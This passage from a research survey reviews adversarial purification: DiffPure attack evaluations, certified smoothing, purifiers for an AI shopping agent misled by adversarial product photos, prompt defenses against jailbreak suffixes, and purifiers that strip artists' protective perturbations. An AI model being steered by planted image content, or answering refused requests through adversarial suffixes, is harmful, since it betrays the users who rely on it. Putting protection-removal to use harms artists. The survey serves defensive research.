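Using exact gradients, Kassis and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 17.2% under worst-of-ten and 39.5% under a majority vote of ten. Their worst-of-ten test is strict because it purifies the image ten times at each of up to 100 attack steps and stops at the first failure. An image can therefore face 1,000 purifications, and even if each had only a 1% chance of failing, at least one would almost certainly fail. When they purified only the final adversarial image, 20 times, accuracy was 30.9%, but that test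 also used a smaller classifier and fewer attack steps.

Du and colleagues object to stopping an attack at the first misclassification, since it may be due to chance. They finish the attack, save the image, and classify it by averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 new purifications, which reduces the effect of chance. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification, but only from 55% to 58% with 50.

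Using exact gradients and this averaging, Du and colleagues measured 42.8% accuracy for DiffPure. When they re-scored examples from other attacks, DiffAttack's left 61.6% accuracy, compared with the 46.9% that Kang and colleagues had reported. According to Du and colleagues, DiffAttack's code for DiffPure still used the adjoint method. Examples made with the adjoint method alone barely reduced accuracy on 100 images, from 93.3% without an attack to 91.7%.

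| Evaluation of DiffPure | Gradient | How the test judges an image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One purification | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | One purification | 46.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Worst of 10 at each attack step | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority vote of 10 | 39.5% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | One purification | 45.7% |
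| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 | 42.8% |
| Du and colleagues, surrogate attack | Surrogate | Average of 50 | 50.6% |
| Du and colleagues, DiffAttack examples | Adjoint, with per-step losses | Average of 50 | 61.6% |

All figures are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier (WideResNet-70-16) than the others (WideResNet-28-10).

The two evaluations with exact gradients differ less than their headline figures do. The 39.5% and 42.8% are both for a defense that combines many runs, and with samples of 256 and 510 images, the three-point gap could be chance. The 17.2% applies if the system purifies each submission only once, as a spam filter might, and one wrong label is enough for the attacker. A defender who can run ten or fifty purifications per image can expect about 40%.

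Kassis and colleagues also tried an attack with no ℓ∞ budget. It gives each pixel its own learned blur filter, so neighboring pixels change together. These smooth, low-frequency changes tend to survive random noise better than isolated pixel changes do. The attack limits the visible change with LPIPS, a measure of image similarity based on a neural network's features. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with a vote of 128, and to 0% on ImageNet with a vote of eight. These figures aren't comparable with results under an ℓ∞ budget, because the attacker may change individual pixels by much more. Even with an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, accuracy under this attack was only 0.8%.

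### Projection or randomness

The usual explanation for DiffPure's robustness is that it projects images back onto the data manifold. Kassis and colleagues argue that attacks defeat this projection by steering the diffusion model itself. Their theorem concerns the gradient of the expected error,

∇ₓ E[probability of a wrong label for the purified image]

They rewrite the expectation as a sum over all paths the purification could take. The classifier's output is fixed for any given purified image, so changing x only changes how likely each path is. They conclude that the attack makes the diffusion model generate adversarial images, and so targets that model rather than the classifier.

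The calculation supports a weaker conclusion. The theorem describes the attack as changing the diffusion model's parameters, but these stay fixed, and only the input changes. An attack on any purifier, even a perfect one, has to change the purifier's output. The proof later switches to the gradient that attackers actually compute, which passes through both the classifier and the purifier. Showing that the diffusion model is at fault would require checking whether the purified images look unnatural, or whether an independent classifier also mislabels them.

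*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu et al., 2025) attributes the robustness to randomness instead of projection. An early result from Nie and colleagues seems to support this. When they removed the random noise from the denoising steps, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. But they measured this with the adjoint method, so the random version may have looked better partly because its gradients were worse.

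Lee and Kim made a similar comparison with surrogate gradients. At the equivalent of t* = 0.1, random denoising kept 44.8% and deterministic denoising 37.2%. At t* = 0.2, the figures were 50.4% and 51.3%. Randomness during denoising therefore explains much less than the first comparison suggested. Both versions start by adding random noise, which may matter more.

Unpredictability can't be the whole explanation, because averaging 50 runs makes the prediction nearly deterministic and DiffPure still keeps about 40%. Averaging over noise also makes a classifier's output change more gradually as its input changes, and certified smoothing derives its guarantee from this effect. This fits Liu and colleagues' emphasis on randomness but doesn't rule out that projection also contributes.

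### Newer purifiers

Lee and Kim proposed their own defense, which purifies an image eight times, adding little noise in the early rounds and more in the last ones, and combines ten of these runs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.8% under PGD with EOT and surrogate gradients. Later defenses, including Liu and colleagues' ADDT, fine-tune the diffusion model for purification.

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao et al., 2026) uses a model that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the visible ones. A small adversarial change can make the model rely on distant, unrelated patches, which worsens the reconstruction. AMRM-Pure therefore adjusts the input in small steps to lower the reconstruction error, much as SOAP lowered its auxiliary loss. The best version uses a diffusion model fine-tuned with a classification loss. On CIFAR-10, it had 93.1% clean accuracy and 62.1% accuracy under 200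 steps of PGD with EOT, compared with 55.8% for ADDT under the same attack.

They report using exact gradients, but each clean-up step, like SOAP's, uses only the sign of the loss gradient. The sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so an exact full-gradient attack on these steps would be the same as BPDA, as with the original energy-based purifier. A convincing test needs to replace the sign function with a smooth approximation, so that the attacker's gradient reflects how the clean-up responds to the input.

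Dou and colleagues also report 75.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 63.4% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size in their table. However, AutoAttack is a demanding test for adversarially trained classifiers but not for random purifiers. Under PGD with EOT, AMRM-Pure's 62.1% is slightly below adversarial training, and DiffPure's 42.8% is about 20 points below it. Adversarial training is also faster at inference, because it needs only one pass through the classifier. On one graphics processor, DiffPure took 12 seconds for a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images and 82 seconds for a batch from ImageNet, while the best version of AMRM-Pure took 30 and 63 seconds.

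### Attacks that transfer between purifiers

All of these white-box tests assume that the attacker knows the purifier. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether keeping the purifier secret helps. They used PGD with EOT to attack a simple diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tried the resulting images on eight other defenses: two blurring filters, JPEG compression, and five diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure and MimicDiffusion. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet-type images, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

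The small budget makes it unlikely that the perturbations simply damaged the images. At the same budget, PGD examples made on one ordinary classifier fooled three others only 2.8% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues also found that examples made on weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers, so the attacker needs a suitable substitute purifier.

However, every purifier fed the same undefended ResNet-50 classifier, to which the attacker had full access. This is a grey-box attack, so the result doesn't show that the examples would transfer if the classifier were also secret. It does undermine defenses that hide their purifier or choose one at random, as MagNet did.

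## 2022 to 2026: guarantees, other inputs and the removal of protective noise

Measured robust accuracy can fall when someone finds a better attack. Certified defenses avoid this problem by proving that no perturbation within a certain distance of an image, called the certified radius, can change the prediction.

### Diffusion denoised smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives such a proof for any classifier f. The defended classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the label that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight ℓ2 guarantee for this procedure. If f gives the top label to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than one half, the prediction stays the same for every change shorter than

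R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. The top label loses the most votes if all of f's errors lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Its share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d equals R. The argument uses only f's votes, so f can include a purifier, and the guarantee holds whether or not an attacker can compute useful gradients.

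Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) therefore puts a custom-trained denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images it both labels correctly and certifies, was 33% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. Their method, diffusion denoised smoothing, works as follows:

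1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the diffusion model's noise level that matches σ, and rescale the noisy image to fit it.
3. Have the model estimate the clean image in a single pass.
4. Classify the estimate.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times for an ImageNet image, count the votes, and compute R from a lower bound on the winning label's share.

DiffPure removes noise in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that a single pass worked better. The usual many-step process adds fresh noise and generates new details to replace those the noise destroyed, which can turn the object into a different one. The single-pass estimate is blurrier but more faithful to the original. Carlini and colleagues also tried a many-step sampler that adds no fresh noise. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it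 needed 35 passes through the diffusion model per copy.

Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 without training any model, 14 points more than any earlier method. Clean accuracy was 82.8%. Part of the gain probably came from the classifier, which had trained on more images than ImageNet contains. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with extra training data reached 63.0% at the same radius, while a smaller one trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%.

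Certified accuracy fell to 54.3% at a radius of 1 and 38.1% at 1.5. Larger radii need more noise because the number of votes limits how certain the defender can be about p. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius R to about 3.2σ. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was only 60.0%.

Later methods improved the results at larger radii. *DiffSmooth* (2023), which adds a second round of smoothing after the purifier, reached 53.0% at a radius of 1.5. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues worked on the classifier instead. The diffusion model misjudges some of the noise, so denoised images still differ from the natural images the classifier was trained on. The team searched for noise that makes the denoised image especially misleading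 and fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting images. They certified 74% of images at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 56% at 1.5. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their three-point leads over Carlini and colleagues at 0.5 and over DiffSmooth at 1.5 could be chance, but their 18-point lead over Carlini and colleagues at 1.5 is too large to be chance.

The standard proof requires that the purifier see only the noisy copy, so it doesn't cover guided purifiers such as GDMP, which also use the original input. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) certify a guided purifier using differential privacy, which bounds how much a noisy computation can reveal about its input. They treat each denoising step as such a computation and add up the bounds. They report that this can improve both clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

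All these radii are small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budgets. A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 color values, so changing each one by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 4/255 × √150,528, or 6.1, which is twelve times the radius of 0.5 at which Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% accuracy. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by only a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. Attacks beyond the certified radius may still fail, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

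The guarantee is also statistical. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on classifiers with deterministic guarantees, argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses. Certification is slow too. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image and processed 825 copies a second, so each certificate took about two minutes.

### Web pages read by AI agents

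An AI shopping agent reads screenshots of whole web pages, so anyone who supplies a picture for a page can try to influence its choice. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) put purifiers in front of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that reads images and text. The agent had to find a requested product among five on a web-shop page.

The attacker could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per color value, which is visible but leaves the product recognizable to people. Grey-box attackers optimized the photo against the undefended model and made some versions robust to compression, rescaling, noise and blur. When the agent had no defense, they got it to choose their product on 43 of 60 pages. White-box attackers started from these photos and optimized them further through the defense.

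| Defense | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the defense | Accuracy, attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier with one noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | at most 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5% | at most 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | at most 80.8% |

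DC-4 is a four-step version of Divide-and-Conquer, a 2025 diffusion purifier that adds more noise to the regions where the model's attention is strongest. It clearly beat JPEG at the same loss of clean accuracy, even against attackers who knew about it. The test used only 60 pages, so the 95% interval around its 57.5% result is wide, from 45% to 70%.

The accuracy figures against informed attackers are upper bounds because the attack may have stopped too early. It used exact gradients through the denoiser, but ran for only 60 steps with two noise draws each. On 20 pages, Lin and colleagues extended the attack to 180 steps and added a restart, which lowered the accuracy of the purifier with one noise level by another 15 points and that of DC-4 by 2.5. They did not report this check for the version with more noise, so its 80.8% is less certain.

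Lin and colleagues also found that a common feature of image purifiers did not suit web pages. Many purifiers shrink the input to 256 × 256 pixels, the size their diffusion model expects. On questions about text in photographs, this lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points because small letters became unreadable. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution and taking a vote of 20 runs lowered it by 4.0 points.

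Adapting the noise to the input did not help. Without its attention mask, DC-4 kept 84.2% accuracy against attackers unaware of the defense, and the difference from the masked version could be chance. SSNI, a purifier that estimates how much noise each input needs, kept 56.7%, while a fixed noise level that lost the same accuracy on clean images kept 75.0%. SSNI added too little noise because the perturbations included gradual changes that its estimator did not distinguish from ordinary image content.

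### Prompts

Attackers can also change text, for example by adding a string of odd characters to a prompt so that a language model answers a request it would normally refuse. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two ways of purifying prompts. One was paraphrasing, in which another language model rewrites the prompt before the protected model reads it. The rewrite usually keeps the request but drops or changes the odd string, which works only in its exact form.

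Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Retokenization randomly splits some tokens into smaller ones without changing the wording. The model can still interpret the text, but it no longer receives the exact token sequence that the attacker optimized.

Both defenses also affect ordinary prompts. Paraphrasing can ruin a request to correct a sentence, find a bug in code or count the words in a passage, because the exact wording is part of the task. Retokenization preserves the wording but gives the model token sequences that were rare in its training data, which can make its answers worse.

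Purifiers for text classifiers resemble image purifiers. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) used a masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words from context. The defense hides random words, lets the model replace them, and combines the classifier's predictions for several reconstructions. This can remove a synonym that an attacker chose to cause an error, but it can also remove a word that determines the correct label, such as "not" in a film review.

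Jain and colleagues found adaptive attacks harder to carry out on language models than on image classifiers, because searching over text takes a lot of computation and existing search methods are weak. They left open whether better search methods would break the defenses. Song and colleagues had also found that attacking PixelDefend took too much computation, but Athalye and colleagues later found a way to attack it with less.

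There is even less evidence about diffusion purifiers for text. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of diffusion models used for attack or defense, covers three such purifiers for text classifiers. It lists backpropagating through a purifier segment by segment, a technique from attacks on image purifiers, among the methods that researchers could transfer to text. Until someone tries strong adaptive attacks on these defenses, high accuracy under ordinary attacks is weak evidence of their robustness.

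### Sound

AudioPure (2023) applies DiffPure's method to sound. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, tested AudioPure on a system that checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. An attack raised it from 1.25% to 69.35% without a defense, but only to 3.85% with AudioPure. Adding AudioPure's noise without then removing it worked almost as well, at 4.05%, so Bai and colleagues concluded that the noise provides most of the robustness and trained a network to choose it.

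Their own adaptive tests complicate this conclusion. When the attacker computed gradients through the whole system, the error rate with AudioPure rose to 10.40%. With plain Gaussian noise, it rose from 3.80% to 41.60%, and with PnP-Gaussian, the simpler version of their learned noise, from 6.70% to 53.30%. Their best version, PnP-Diff-2, reached 9.35%, although it never removes its noise. Adding a denoiser to the one-step version, PnP-Diff, raised the error rate from 11.15% to 11.95% or 20.60%, depending on the denoiser. Against an informed attacker, denoising therefore helped with plain Gaussian noise but not with the learned noise.

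*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) presents a defense for detectors of computer-generated speech. Strong purification can erase the traces that distinguish fake speech from real speech, so the defense first purifies each recording lightly and purifies it strongly only if the detector's score drops sharply. The adaptive test used only BPDA with EOT, on 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, and evaluations with BPDA have badly overstated the robustness of image purifiers. Even in this test, simply rounding the sound values gave a lower combined clean and adversarial error on one of the two detectors (20.0%) than the defense did (25.0%).

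### Removing protective perturbations

Some people add adversarial noise to their own images before publishing them. These protective perturbations are meant to stop AI models from imitating an artist's style or a person's face. A related technique produces unlearnable examples, training images with added noise that gives a model an easy but useless pattern to learn, so it performs badly on ordinary images. In both cases, the person purifying the images is trying to get around the owner's protection.

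An adaptive attacker chooses a perturbation after the defense is final, but an artist has to choose one before publishing and can't change copies that others have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can try several purifiers or wait years for a better one, so the protection has to withstand purifiers that don't exist yet.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the protection tools Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They purified protected artworks, trained image generators on the results, and asked people to compare the imitations with ones made from unprotected art. They concluded that simple, widely available methods, including ordinary image upscaling, could get around all three tools.

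Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, did the same for unlearnable examples. Their method, AVATAR, purifies the protected images much as DiffPure does, then trains a classifier on them. It worked better than adversarial training against a range of protections, even when the diffusion model was trained on different data. They also proved that the noise needed to remove a protective perturbation grows with the perturbation's size. A larger perturbation might resist purification better, but it would also degrade the published image more.

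*Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents UDAP, a purifier for images meant to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. UDAP converts an image into the generator's internal code, runs the diffusion process towards noise and back without adding randomness, and measures how far the result is from the input. This error averaged 0.004 for clean images and between 0.034 and 0.669 across three kinds of protected images. UDAP adjusts the code until the error falls to a level typical of clean images, then turns the code back into an image.

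To test UDAP, Zheng and colleagues used sets of four photos per person. They purified protected photos, trained Stable Diffusion on them with DreamBooth, a method for teaching it a new subject, and scored how closely the generated faces matched the person. These are their results on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution face photographs, where unprotected photos gave a score of 0.63:

| Protection | No purification | DiffPure | UDAP |
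|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Anti-Diffusion | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| PID | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| MetaCloak | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

UDAP undid almost all of Anti-DreamBooth's effect. Mist offered little protection in this test even before purification. MetaCloak and Anti-Diffusion, which Zheng and colleagues describe as designed to resist purification, held up best against DiffPure. After UDAP, 24% of the generated images still contained no detectable face with MetaCloak and 22% with Anti-Diffusion, compared with 9% for unprotected photos. Better protections can therefore still reduce the quality of an imitation, but these two were not designed to resist UDAP, and images published with them can't be updated.

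The University of Chicago researchers who make Glaze acknowledge that it isn't a permanent solution and that future methods may overcome it. The best argument for such tools is that they make imitation require more resources in the meantime. How much this helps depends on how many images the imitator needs to clean. UDAP took about three seconds to clean each image on eight graphics processors. At that rate, cleaning four photos to imitate one person would take about twelve seconds, while cleaning a million images would take about five weeks.
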